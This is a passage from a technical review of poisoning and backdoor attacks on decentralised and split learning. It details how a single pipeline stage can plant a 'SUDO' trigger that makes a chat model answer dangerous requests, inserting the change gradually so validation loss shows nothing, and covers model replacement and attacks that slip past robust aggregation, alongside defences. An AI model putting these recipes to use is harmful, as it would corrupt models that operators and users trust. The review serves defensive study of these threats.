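The delay and invisible noise attacks might save a free-rider some work, but only with shortcuts that nobody has tested. The delay attack resends the true value from 100 steps earlier, so a worker that kept it up would have to go on computing true values. A free-rider could avoid this by storing 100 old outputs and sending them repeatedly. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' setup, each output contained about 12.6 million numbers, so 100 of them would take up about 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Invisible noise requires the mean and standard deviation of the true values, but a worker could estimate these occasionally and reuse them.

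A free-rider that hopes to own a share of the model would probably harm it least by skipping the backward pass, which typically accounts for about two-thirds of the work. Sending zeros forward ruins the output, but sending zeros back raised the loss by only 0.12. The worker would still have to compute its activations honestly and contribute something plausible to its stage's average.

A free-rider could also forward its input unchanged, which Dolatabadi and colleagues don't include among their seven attacks. Later stages might tolerate this better than zeros or noise because of the residual connections. Lu and colleagues' defence relies on a similar tolerance when it bypasses suspected stages. Free-riders can also stay inactive until training is nearly finished, a tactic that Dolatabadi and colleagues mention but don't test.

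### How these attacks differ from data-parallel ones

Attackers can also flip, scale or add noise to weight gradients under data parallelism, but averaging dilutes the false values. Replicas seem to have partly protected Dolatabadi and colleagues' pipeline in the same way. Flipping activations there raised perplexity by about a third, from 46 to 61, while the same attack on Lu and colleagues' single pipeline usually raised it many times over at attack rates of 0.5 and above. The comparison is rough because the models, training and share of corrupted data differed.

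Invisible noise is based on a subtle data-parallel attack from *A Little Is Enough*, a 2019 paper by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg about getting past defences for distributed learning. Dolatabadi and colleagues, who adapted the attack, describe the idea as replacing honest values with ones at the edge of what is statistically normal.

Data parallelism makes such an attacker harder to detect. Honest workers compute different weight gradients because each has different data, and a defence has to tolerate those differences. An attacker can therefore shift its own gradient by about as much as the defence allows. Shifting it in the same direction at every step would do more harm than adding random noise, which tends to average out.

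The pipeline version instead discards the true activation and replaces it with random noise that has the same mean and a multiple of the original spread. The values may look statistically ordinary, but they contain almost no information about the text. This would explain why the loss was nearly the same for all three versions of the attack, since changing the size of the noise could not remove information that was already gone.

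The attack therefore does not show that a small change to an activation can stop training. Bias addition is a closer test because it adds noise to the true activation, and it raised the loss only from 3.821 to 3.892. But that noise was random, and consistently shifting activations in one direction would be closer to the most harmful data-parallel strategy. Dolatabadi and colleagues built an attack of that kind to try to evade their own defence.

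## Planting a backdoor from a single stage

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by training a model on examples that pair a trigger with the response the attacker wants. This requires control over some of the training text and the correct answers. A worker in the middle of a pipeline controls neither and never sees the model's final output. It can still disrupt training, which only requires passing on wrong values, but a backdoor has to connect a particular input to a particular output, and both lie outside the worker's stage.

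Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that an attacker who controls a single intermediate stage can plant a backdoor. Their backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, made a small language model answer dangerous requests when the prompt ended with the word "SUDO". They describe the attack as the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism. The attacker did not need to see the training data. It altered its own stage's weights during the run, using a change worked out beforehand.

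### Preparing the change in advance

The attacker needs a private copy of the whole model as it was before fine-tuning. This is a realistic assumption when strangers fine-tune a published model together. On this copy, the attacker can choose the prompts, write the answers and compute the loss, none of which it can do in the pipeline.

Ersoy and colleagues trained such a copy on a public collection of dangerous requests, each with a desirable and an undesirable response. They treated the undesirable response as correct if the trigger was present and the desirable response as correct otherwise. They also froze every stage except the one the attacker would hold in the real run, so training could change only that stage's weights.

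Training fits the backdoor to the frozen stages on either side of the attacker's stage. The earlier stages encode the trigger in their activations, so the attacker's stage can learn to detect it. The activation gradients that return through the later stages determine how the attacker's stage must change its output to produce the harmful answer.

If the attacker holds stage a, it finishes the preparation by subtracting that stage's original weights from its new ones:

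τₐ = θₐ(backdoored) − θₐ(original).

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) calls such a difference a task vector, defined as a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Ilharco and colleagues found that adding the vector to a model can transfer the ability to do the task without further training. When they added pairs of vectors from eight image-classification tasks, the combined models kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of separately fine-tuned models. Vectors for different tasks were also nearly orthogonal, meaning they changed the weights in almost unrelated directions. This suggests an attacker could add a backdoor to a model without spoiling what it is learning from honest data.

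### Adding it in small portions

In the real run, the attacker trains its stage as instructed, but at regular intervals it also adds a fraction w of the prepared vector:

θₐ ← θₐ + wτₐ.

Of the settings Ersoy and colleagues tried, w = 0.1 every 25 steps worked best. Their algorithm stops once the fractions add up to 1, so it makes ten additions, the first at step 25 and the last at step 250. The run lasted 750 steps, so the attacker behaved honestly for the last two-thirds of it.

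Adding the whole vector at once is much easier to notice. Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a summary from the decentralised-training company where Ersoy and Blagoev work, reports a huge spike in validation loss when the attacker does this at the start. The model is then identical to the attacker's private backdoored copy, so the spike means that this copy was much worse than the original model at predicting the fine-tuning text. The vector was therefore more harmful to other tasks than the image results suggest. When the attacker adds the vector in small portions, 25 honest steps follow each addition, and all the stages can adapt before the next one. This probably explains why the loss stayed close to normal.

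A verifier that recomputed the attacker's messages from the attacker's altered weights would find no error, so it would also have to check how those weights had changed.

### What the backdoor did

Ersoy and colleagues attacked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter chat model. They divided its 16 layers into four equal stages, gave the attacker the second, and fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. They tested it on dangerous prompts held out of training and used Llama Guard 3, a separate model, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

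| Model | Prompts | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without an attack | No trigger | About 20% |
| Attacked in ten portions | No trigger | Similar to the model without an attack |
| Attacked in ten portions | With trigger | 94% |
| Attacked in ten portions, then given safety training | With trigger | Over 60% |
| Attacked with one full-size addition at the start, then given safety training | With trigger | Backdoor erased |

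The trigger reduced the share of safe answers from 80% to 6%. Ersoy and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals even without an attacker, which would explain the 20% of answers that were unsafe without the trigger. The backdoor therefore accounts for about 74 percentage points of the 94% of answers that were unsafe with it. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would find the model about as safe as an honestly trained one, and would see no warning in the validation loss either.

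The safety training consisted of 500 steps on the desirable responses from the same collection of dangerous requests. Ersoy and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that gradual insertion makes the backdoor more durable as well as harder to notice. But the two attacks also differed in timing. The full-size addition went through 750 steps of fine-tuning before the safety training began, while the last of the ten portions went through only 500. A full-size addition at step 250 would have shown how much of the difference came from the size of the portions.

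The safety training was also mild. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one the attacker used to prepare the backdoor, with the same batch size, number of steps and optimiser, Adam. Adam's steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the safety training could move each weight only about a tenth as far. A higher rate might have removed more of the backdoor, but it might also have erased some of what the model had learned about finance. The defender did have one advantage, which was that its examples came from the same collection as the attacker's. Gensyn concludes that a backdoor can be hard to erase for someone who doesn't know the trigger. The result is consistent with that, but one mild attempt is weak evidence of how hard removal would be.

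### How far the result extends

Ersoy and colleagues tested one small model, one trigger and one position in the pipeline. They chose the second stage as an example of an intermediate one. They fine-tuned only on finance, although they write in their abstract that the attack works "independent of the learned domain or dataset". They did show that an attacker can prepare the vector without the fine-tuning data.

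The attacked stage also held a quarter of the model's layers. In a pipeline with 16 equal stages (Orion-100B has 16), an attacker who controlled one stage would hold a sixteenth of the layers, and it is unknown whether that would be enough to plant a backdoor.

The attacker must also know which layers it will hold, although Ersoy and colleagues point out that it could do extra work to prepare a separate vector for every possible stage. Its need for a copy of the whole model is harder to avoid when strangers train a model from scratch, because the weights change throughout the run and a worker that downloads only its own stage has no complete model to prepare the attack on. Even in fine-tuning, the prepared vector fits the other stages as they were at the start. Those stages probably changed little here, because fine-tuning was short and used a low learning rate. A longer run or a higher learning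 rate might make the vector fit them less well, but this is untested.

The only defence Ersoy and colleagues tested was the later safety training, and they left countermeasures to future work. Gensyn suggests that verification based on how well the model is learning may offer no security, and the experiment supports this for one measure, validation loss. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on another model or a test of a pipeline defence against this attack.

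### Why a few layers can carry a backdoor

Earlier work on image classifiers found that a backdoor can depend on a small part of a network. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, trained a five-layer network on clean images, then trained a copy of it on images with a trigger. They swapped layers between the two networks one at a time and found that only the weights of the first fully connected layer mattered. Replacing these weights with the clean version disabled the backdoor, and moving them into the clean network created it. In two larger image models, ResNet18 and VGG19, the backdoor also depended on a small subset of the layers.

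Zhuang and colleagues call these layers backdoor-critical and suggest that they tend to lie deeper in a network, where layers combine simple features into more complex ones. They found these layers by training the whole network and then looking for where the backdoor had formed. The pipeline attacker trains only its own stage, which forces the backdoor into the layers it will control, even if a backdoor would form elsewhere when the whole network is trained. So even if the same pattern holds for language models, an attacker would not necessarily need luck to be assigned a useful stage.

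Freezing the other stages also avoids a problem with moving layers between models. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, report that transplanting layers often damages both the backdoor and the model's ordinary accuracy, because each layer depends on the outputs of the layers before it. They fix this by freezing the rest of the network and fine-tuning only the transplanted layers, which is how the pipeline attacker trains its stage from the start. Like Zhuang and colleagues, they tested only image classifiers.

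*BadEdit* (2024) provides more direct evidence from language models. It planted backdoors in GPT2-XL and GPT-J by directly editing the weights of some of their feed-forward components, which reduced the models' performance on clean test data by less than 1%. Three baseline methods reduced that performance by up to 87% in some settings, probably because the models overfitted the 15 examples available.

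*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) comes closer to the goal of the pipeline attack, since its backdoor also makes a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. The attacker needs a few public examples and write access to the model's weights before deployment. A worker who holds the only copy of a stage has that access to its layers until handing them over. In principle, such a worker could wait until fine-tuning ended to insert the backdoor, so that no later honest training would weaken it. But the other stages could not then adapt to the edit, and an operator who tested the assembled model might notice a loss of quality.

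### When every participant holds the whole model

In federated learning, each participant trains a complete copy of a model on its own private data, and a server averages the results. An attacker there can edit every layer and choose its own training examples, which an attacker controlling a single pipeline stage cannot do. But the server averages the attacker's model with those of many honest participants. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit et al., 2018) found that this averaging cancels most of an ordinary backdoor, and that the shared model soon forgets the rest.

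Their solution was model replacement, in which the attacker enlarges its change so that it survives the averaging. Let G be the current shared model and X the backdoored model that the attacker wants to put in its place. The server adds η/n times each participant's change to G, where n is the number of participants and η is a setting that controls how far the shared model moves. The attacker therefore submits

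G + (n/η)(X − G).

The factor n/η cancels the server's η/n, so the new shared model is approximately X if the honest participants' changes roughly cancel one another. This approximation becomes more accurate as training converges. In the experiments, n/η was about 100, and a single malicious submission raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% without affecting the main task. The backdoor's accuracy then declined gradually over later rounds.

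Model replacement needed far fewer malicious participants than poisoned data alone. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough for 50% backdoor accuracy. For data poisoning, Bagdasaryan and colleagues give a figure of 400 participants in their introduction and 2.5% of the total, or about 2,000, in their results. Even 400 is 50 times as many as model replacement needed. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as the others continue training.

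How fast a backdoor fades seems to depend on its trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors with common trigger sentences tended to disappear sooner, and suggested that honest participants' data overwrote them. The word "SUDO" is presumably rare in conversations about finance, which may help explain why the pipeline backdoor survived 500 honest steps.

Large language models are also vulnerable to attackers who hold a complete copy. In *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a single malicious participant implanted a trigger that bypasses a model's safety training. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, and the defences detected it only 7% of the time. Both defences ran on the server and examined each submitted model, one by measuring its performance on ordinary tasks and the other by giving it malicious prompts. A pipeline stage produces no text by itself, so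 an operator would have to assemble the whole model before applying either check.

An attacker who can supply text may not need to touch the weights. Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* describes attacks on a form of reinforcement learning in which participants exchange written answers and train on the ones that earn a high reward. The attacker writes answers that earn full reward but also contain an unwanted phrase. When a quarter of the participants were malicious, nearly all the honest models began reproducing the phrase within 20 rounds. The attack needed no trigger, so it was not strictly a backdoor. It was also easier to catch because the poisoned text was readable, and another language model judging the answers blocked over 90% of it. A malicious pipeline stage has no comparable way to insert text, so a judge would have no text from it to check.

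### What replicas of the attacked stage would change

Ersoy and colleagues' attacker held the only copy of its stage. If other devices held replicas of that stage, the attacker would have to deal with averaging, as it would in federated learning. Nobody has tested the attack with replicated stages, and the effect of replication should depend on what the replicas exchange.

Suppose first that the replicas average their weights. If one of eight replicas adds a tenth of the prepared vector, only an eightieth reaches the shared weights, so ten additions deliver an eighth of the vector. To deliver all of it, the attacker could multiply each addition by eight, which is model replacement applied to a single stage. It could also make 80 small additions, but at one every 25 steps these would take 2,000 steps, much longer than the 750-step run. Controlling several replicas would proportionally reduce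 the scaling or number of additions needed. A smaller total might also be enough, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues still achieved good backdoor accuracy with less than the full scaling factor, but Ersoy and colleagues did not measure how the backdoor's strength varied with the total amount added.

Replicas would also let a defender compare updates to the same stage. The attacker prepared its vector over 500 steps, at the same peak learning rate as the real run. Each addition was a tenth of that vector, which would equal 50 ordinary steps if the 500 all moved a weight in the same direction, or about two if they moved it at random. Each addition was therefore probably larger than an honest step, and multiplying it by eight would make it stand out more. Robust aggregation could exploit this difference if most of the stage's replicas were honest. The comparison would be harder if replicas averaged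 only occasionally, because honest copies drift apart between averages.

If the replicas instead average their weight gradients and each applies the result to its own copy, a direct edit stays on the attacker's machine. It could still reach the finished model if the operator took the final weights from the attacker's copy, or if devices that joined later downloaded their starting weights from it. The attacker could also try to put the backdoor into the gradients it contributes. An optimiser such as AdamW rescales gradients before applying them, so the attacker couldn't add an exact portion of the vector this way, but persistently pushing the weights in the same direction might have a similar effect.

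Averaging also spreads any part of a backdoor that it fails to remove. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (September 2026) examines participants who fine-tune adapters, small sets of additional weights, and average them with their neighbours' adapters. An honest participant that averages in a backdoored adapter absorbs part of the backdoor and passes it on in the next round. Replicas that average their weights would spread a diluted backdoor through the whole stage in the same way, so removing the attacker would no longer remove the backdoor.

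Honest training may weaken the backdoor between additions. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) study a setting where a model owner delegates training to several outside trainers, some of them malicious. They model how honest updates absorb malicious ones as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with set probabilities. In their experiments, checking 10% of the training steps suppressed backdoors significantly without making the model less useful. That result reflects both honest updates and audits, whereas Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline had no audits. Their fine-tuning data also presumably rarely contained the trigger word, so it provided little training signal to unlearn the response to it. Adding replicas that trained on more of the same data would dilute new additions, but might do little to remove a backdoor already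 in the shared weights.

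## Split learning: attacks and defences when a model is cut in two

Split learning divides a network between a server and clients that own the training data, so that the clients can train a large model without handing over their data. Activations, which papers on split learning call "smashed data" or "embeddings", cross the cut and activation gradients return, as they do between pipeline stages. Researchers have tried a wider variety of attacks on split learning than on pipelines, though mostly with small image classifiers.

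Research on split learning and on pipelines also tends to assume different attackers. The pipeline threat model assumes that the machines at both ends are honest and that any attacker is in the middle. In split learning, the attackers are usually clients, who hold one or both ends of the model, and most papers assume the server is honest. Split-learning experiments therefore offer some evidence about what a malicious first or last stage could do in a pipeline, which so far has only been inferred from the equations.

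### Who holds what

In the basic form of sequential split learning, the client holds the first layers of the network and the server holds the rest. The client sends its activations and labels to the server, which computes the loss and returns the activation gradient. At the end of its turn, the client passes its updated layers to the next client, so only one client trains at a time. The U-shaped form also puts the last layers on the client, so the client computes the loss itself and keeps its labels private.

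SplitFed lets clients work in parallel. Each trains its own copy of the first layers, and one server averages the copies, as in federated learning. A second server trains the rest of the network on the activations and labels that all the clients send.

Vertical split learning is for organisations that hold different data about the same people, such as a bank and an online shop. Each organisation, or party, uses its own network to turn its data into activations. The server joins these activations, holds the labels, and trains the layers that make the prediction.

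| Arrangement | Who sees the inputs | Who sees the labels | Who holds which weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, basic | Each client, its own | Each client, its own; the server | Clients pass on the first layers; the server holds the rest |
| Sequential, U-shaped | Each client, its own | Each client, its own | Clients pass on the first and last layers; the server holds the middle |
| SplitFed | Each client, its own | Each client, its own; the server | Clients hold copies of the first layers; the server holds the rest |
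| Vertical | Each party, its part of every record | The server | Each party holds its own first layers; the server holds the rest |
| Pipeline | The first stage | The last stage | An intermediate stage holds one group of middle layers |

The server in U-shaped split learning is in the same position as an intermediate pipeline stage, with someone else's layers before and after its own. Like an intermediate stage, a party in a vertical split never receives the labels. Not receiving them matters less in a language model, where the label at each position is the next token. A stage that knows which tokens it is processing, as the middle workers in Pluralis-8B presumably did, also knows the labels.

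### Backdoors from a client

A malicious client can plant a backdoor by training on poisoned examples during its turn. According to *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), the backdoor can last because the next honest client continues training from the altered weights, and nothing resets the model between rounds. But training by honest clients can also gradually remove a backdoor. Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) call this the cancellation effect in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, but they still expected attacks by clients to be feasible.

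Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSplit*, tested such attacks in the U-shaped form, with two malicious clients out of ten. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a coloured rectangle in a picture made the model give the attacker's chosen answer every time. The model still classified 66.6% of ordinary pictures correctly. A second backdoor, which used a naturally occurring trigger, made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds 59.3% of the time.

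The attack was strongest when malicious clients poisoned half of their examples. Rieger and colleagues suggest that a higher share made the model overfit to the attacker's chosen class, a change that honest clients could easily undo.

These clients controlled the inputs, the labels and the loss. Their success suggests that an attacker who held both ends of a pipeline could choose the trigger and the response. However, the largest network had only 67 million parameters, and none of the networks processed language.

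### VILLAIN: a trigger in the activations

A party in a vertical split cannot change labels, so it has to attach its trigger to records that already belong to the class it wants the trigger to produce. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that the party can identify these records from the gradients the server returns.

The attacker needs one record that it knows to be in the target class. For some other record i, it first sends the true activation and receives the gradient gᵢ. The next time record i comes up, it sends the known record's activation instead and receives ĝᵢ. If both records belong to the target class, the substitute fits the label well, so the loss and the gradient stay small. The attacker infers a match when

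‖ĝᵢ‖ / ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ θ and ‖gᵢ‖ ≤ μ,

where θ and μ are thresholds. To limit the number of swaps, the attacker trains a small classifier to pick likely candidates, 14 from each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10. About 96% of the records it then assigned to the target class did belong there.

In the second part of the attack, the party adds a pattern to the activations e of these records:

ê = e + M ⊙ βΔ.

The mask M selects the numbers that vary most between records, where an addition is hardest to notice. Δ repeats the sequence +δ, +δ, −δ, −δ, where δ is the average standard deviation of the selected numbers, and β sets the strength of this pattern. During training, the attacker randomly leaves out parts of the pattern and varies its strength, so that the server's layers learn to recognise more than one exact version of it.

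With two parties and 1% of the attacker's activations altered, the backdoor succeeded 98.7% of the time on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images was 76.9%, against 78.3% without an attack. A fixed pattern that overwrote part of the activation, without the random variation, succeeded only 23.7% of the time.

The attack weakened as the number of parties grew. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 98.6% with four parties, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. With sixteen parties, the attacker supplied only a sixteenth of the combined activation, and its guesses about labels were also less accurate. An intermediate pipeline stage supplies the whole activation for a microbatch, so its influence is not diluted in this way.

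Bai and colleagues tried several defences and found that most either left the backdoor in place or also damaged ordinary accuracy. For example, smoothing the activations at the strongest setting reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 only from 98.4% to 95.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 76.1% to 68.2%. They also argue that a server cannot find the attacker by comparing the parties with one another, because each party's activations describe different features. They suggest comparing each party with its own past behaviour instead.

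A VILLAIN attacker stays in the system after training and can add the pattern to an activation whenever it wants to set off the backdoor. A pipeline worker normally leaves when training ends. For the method to work there, the attacker's stage would have to produce the pattern from a trigger in the text, using weights that stay in the finished model. The honest later stages would learn to respond to the pattern, so part of the backdoor would lie in layers the attacker never held. The attacker would also need training text that already contains the response it wants, because it could not change the labels. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack on a language model.

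### Backdoors from the server

Tajalli and colleagues reversed the usual threat model by assuming honest clients and a malicious server in the basic sequential form of split learning. The server can influence the clients' layers only through the gradients it returns. An attacker who controls a pipeline stage and wants to corrupt earlier stages without changing its activations is also limited to gradients, but lacks this server's control of the loss.

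In the first of two attacks, the server secretly trained its own imitation of a client on pictures with a trigger. It then combined the honest client's loss with the imitation's:

L = αL(honest) + (1 − α)L(poisoned),

and sent the resulting gradients back. In the second attack, the server trained an autoencoder, here a network that converts an honest client's activation into the one a backdoored client would have sent. It applied this to half of the incoming activations, computed the gradient for the converted version, and returned it to the client as if it belonged to the original.

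Tajalli and colleagues tested the attacks under favourable conditions, including an 8 × 8 pixel trigger in pictures no larger than 32 × 32. At best, the first attack succeeded 100% of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10 and on pictures of clothing, it succeeded about 79% of the time against one of the three networks in the best settings, but most attempts failed, and the attack generally did worse when clients held more layers. The autoencoder attack rarely did better than chance. Even on MNIST, a 4 × 4 trigger succeeded at most 30% of the time.

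They explain the failures with the chain rule. A layer's weight gradient is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. The server chooses the output gradient, but the input depends on the honest client's pictures, which never contain the trigger. To imitate training on triggered pictures, the server would have to correct the gradient at every layer for the difference between that layer's inputs on clean and triggered pictures, which it cannot see. This rules out an exact reproduction of poisoned training, but not a rougher imitation that works well enough.

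MNIST is probably an exception because the honest client's few layers pass a large square trigger through almost unchanged, so the server's backdoored layers can detect it without the client's layers having to learn it. In a published language model, the early layers already represent every word in the vocabulary, which may be why the single-stage attack with the trigger "SUDO" could succeed without changing them.

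Other researchers have since planted backdoors from the server more indirectly. The server trains a shadow model that contains the backdoor, then steers the clients' layers towards the shadow model's using a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the two apart. The attacker needs only hundreds or thousands of examples of its own. The negative results of Tajalli and colleagues are therefore evidence about two particular attacks and do not show that gradients can never carry a backdoor backwards.

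### Does a smaller share of the model protect SplitFed?

In SplitFed, a malicious client holds only part of the network. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the client therefore has fewer weights to manipulate in a disruption attack, and reports that accuracy fell five times less than in federated learning. *MISA* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2023) rejects the idea that SplitFed is robust and reports a collapse in accuracy.

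Khan and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers took the average of the honest updates and, for each weight, subtracted a multiple of the updates' standard deviation. They used the largest multiple that would get past the server's aggregation rule, which was either the median or the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. The table gives the fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, for two networks cut at three depths.

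| Network and rule | Shallow cut | Middle cut | Deep cut | Federated learning (whole model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, trimmed mean | 14.7 | 40.9 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
| VGG11, median | 6.8 | 36.9 | 39.5 | 39.5 |
| AlexNet, trimmed mean | 9.1 | 29.4 | 41.4 | 49.3 |
| AlexNet, median | 7.4 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 29.2 |

The fivefold advantage appears only at the shallow cut, and only in some rows. With VGG11, most of it is gone by the middle cut, where the attack does about 90% as much damage as in federated learning.

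These attackers altered only the clients' weights. Khan and colleagues pointed out that a client could also falsify its activations, but left this untested. Wan and colleagues took up that idea. If x is a true activation, x̄ is the average activation for the same label and σ is the standard deviation, their attacker sends

x̂ = 0.05x + 0.95x̄ − 1.5σ.

The false activation retains little information about the individual image, and the shift always has the same sign. The attacker also moves its copy of the first layers as far from the honest average as it can without standing out more than the most unusual honest copy. The server's layers and the clients' layers then learn from different errors and no longer work properly together.

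Wan and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious clients out of 100. They cut a network with five convolutional layers at the third. This table shows the fall in accuracy under three rules. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours.

| Attack | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues' attack | 42.1 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| MISA, activations only | 5.9 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
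| MISA, client weights only | 4.8 | 30.0 | 22.7 |
| MISA, both | 15.2 | 33.0 | 37.9 |

Under the median and Krum, the combined attack does more harm than the sum of its two parts, which supports the claim that the misfit matters. Under the trimmed mean, it does slightly less harm than the sum. Khan and colleagues' attack is also severe in this test, although it does not change the activations. The papers' results differ less than their claims. A fall of 37.9 points at a middle cut is close to the 36.9 that Khan and colleagues measured for VGG11, and both groups found that deeper cuts help the attacker.

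Their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge also differ. Khan and colleagues let the attacker see the honest clients' gradients and tailor the attack to the server's rule, so they describe their results as an upper bound on what that attack can do. Wan and colleagues say their attacker doesn't know the rule and controls only its own clients, but their formula for the weights uses the honest clients' models. An attacker could perhaps estimate those models by training copies honestly on its own clients' data, but Wan and colleagues don't say they did this.

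Wan and colleagues showed that malicious clients can affect the server's layers even when the client part of the model is small. They did not compare SplitFed with federated learning, so their work does not refute the claim that SplitFed is more robust. The same reasoning applies to pipelines. Thinner stages would give each worker fewer weights to tamper with, but in a transformer the activation a worker sends is the same size whether its stage has one layer or ten.

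### How SafeSplit checks each turn

When clients take turns training, each starts from different weights, so the server cannot compare them as it would in federated learning. It also cannot wait until the end of a round to look for attackers, because every client after a malicious one would have trained on a poisoned model. Rieger and colleagues designed SafeSplit to check the server's own layers after each turn. SafeSplit needs no access to the clients' data or layers, but it assumes that most clients are honest.

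With N clients, the server keeps a copy of its layers, B, from the end of each of the last N turns. After every turn, it carries out these steps:

1. It calculates how each turn changed the layers, Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses a grid of numbers as a sum of waves, and keeps the low frequencies.
2. It measures the distance between every pair of these results. Each turn's first score is the sum of its distances to the N/2 + 1 closest turns.
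3. It computes a "rotational distance" for each turn, [arctan(Bₜ) − arctan(Bₜ₋₁)] / 2πΔt, where Δt is the time between updates. It compares the turns again to get a second score.
4. It accepts a turn as benign only if both scores are among the N/2 + 1 lowest.
5. It works backwards from the latest turn to the first benign one, restores its layers from that point, and tells the next client which earlier client's first and last layers to use with them.

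The method assumes that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned from honest clients, so learning it requires an unusually large change. Rieger and colleagues expect this change to appear mainly in the low frequencies. The method doesn't ban a client when it discards their work, because the client may have been honest.

The two scores rank turns against each other instead of applying a fixed limit. With ten clients, each score excludes four of the ten stored turns even if no client is malicious, so some honest work will be lost. Each score keeps the other six, and any two sets of six out of ten share at least two turns, so the server will always find a state to return to.

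Rieger and colleagues say that the second score captures the direction of a change and is robust to its size. Their formula does not obviously do this. For weights well below 1, arctan(w) is almost equal to w, so the result is close to the ordinary difference between successive weights.

The defence nevertheless worked well in their experiments, which again had two malicious clients out of ten.

| Data and trigger | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, SafeSplit | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SafeSplit |
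|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rectangle | 100.0% | 0.3% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| CIFAR-10, striped background | 59.3% | 0.0% | 66.6% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), rectangle | 93.3% | 0.1% | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| MNIST, rectangle | 86.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| FMNIST (clothing), rectangle | 79.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 84.6% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs), rectangle | 30.0% | 0.6% | 58.0% | 63.7% |

With the defence, accuracy fell most in the striped-background test, by 3.9 points, and the discarded turns may account for some of that drop. Rieger and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and trained their layers to keep one of the two scores low. The backdoor's success rate stayed at 0% even when such an attacker knew the server's weights, which a real client would not. The paper does not describe an attack that kept both scores low at once, which would have been a harder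 test.

*ZORRO* (2025) drops the assumption of an honest majority. It moves the check to the clients, who examine their own updates in the frequency domain. Each client supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the check correctly, which others can verify without learning its weights. A malicious client must then either reveal its backdoor or risk exclusion from training.

### Filtering activations in a vertical split

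SafeSplit examines weights after a client's turn, but the parties in a vertical split train simultaneously and never share their layers. Defences for vertical splits therefore examine activations. *VFLIP* (2024) identifies activations that carry a trigger and removes its influence, using a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct hidden parts of its input. This presumably works because the parties' data describe the same record, so the honest parties' activations help to predict what the suspect party's activation should contain. An attacker who adapts the trigger to get past the autoencoder loses much of the backdoor's success.

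*SecureSplit* (2026) also tries to identify poisoned activations and exclude them from training. It assumes that most of the training data is benign, because an attacker who poisoned most of it would be easy to detect. This assumption is reasonable against VILLAIN, which alters 1% of the attacker's activations. But a malicious stage in a single pipeline could alter every activation that the next stage receives, leaving the filter without a benign majority.

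*ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) distinguishes attacks that poison a party's raw data from those that manipulate its activations directly, as VILLAIN does, and describes direct manipulation as stealthier. Its defence relies on the consistency of prototypes, which in classification are typical examples of each class. This may be hard to apply to a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens rather than a small set of classes.

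### Which ideas need more than one client

SafeSplit's comparison depends on many clients taking turns to train the same layers. In a pipeline with one worker per stage, a stage's history would contain only that worker's updates, and if the worker had been malicious from the start, none of them would be honest. A neighbouring honest stage could also keep a history, but every update in it would depend on messages from the same attacker.

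SWARM's random routing might provide a substitute for the turns that clients take in split learning. An honest worker could group its microbatches by the worker that supplied the activations, calculate a separate weight gradient for each group, and look for groups whose gradients point in an unusual direction. This is untested, and it would work only if the previous stage had several workers and most of them were honest.

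A pipeline operator could roll back an attack without having several clients, by storing earlier weights and restoring them, but would need another way to tell which version was clean. The operator would also have to restore every stage to the same point, because honest stages adapt to a malicious one. SafeSplit similarly restores the clients' layers along with the server's.

The median and trimmed mean in the SplitFed experiments need several copies of the same layers, so a pipeline could use them only if its stages were replicated. *VFLIP* needs several parties with information about the same record, whereas a pipeline sends a single activation from each stage to the next. Bai and colleagues' suggestion of comparing a participant with its own past behaviour is the easiest to transfer, because it requires only one worker. Running averages of a stage's messages could serve as the reference,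 although a worker that had been dishonest from the start would still match its own average.

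## Dividing single layers, experts or parameter shards

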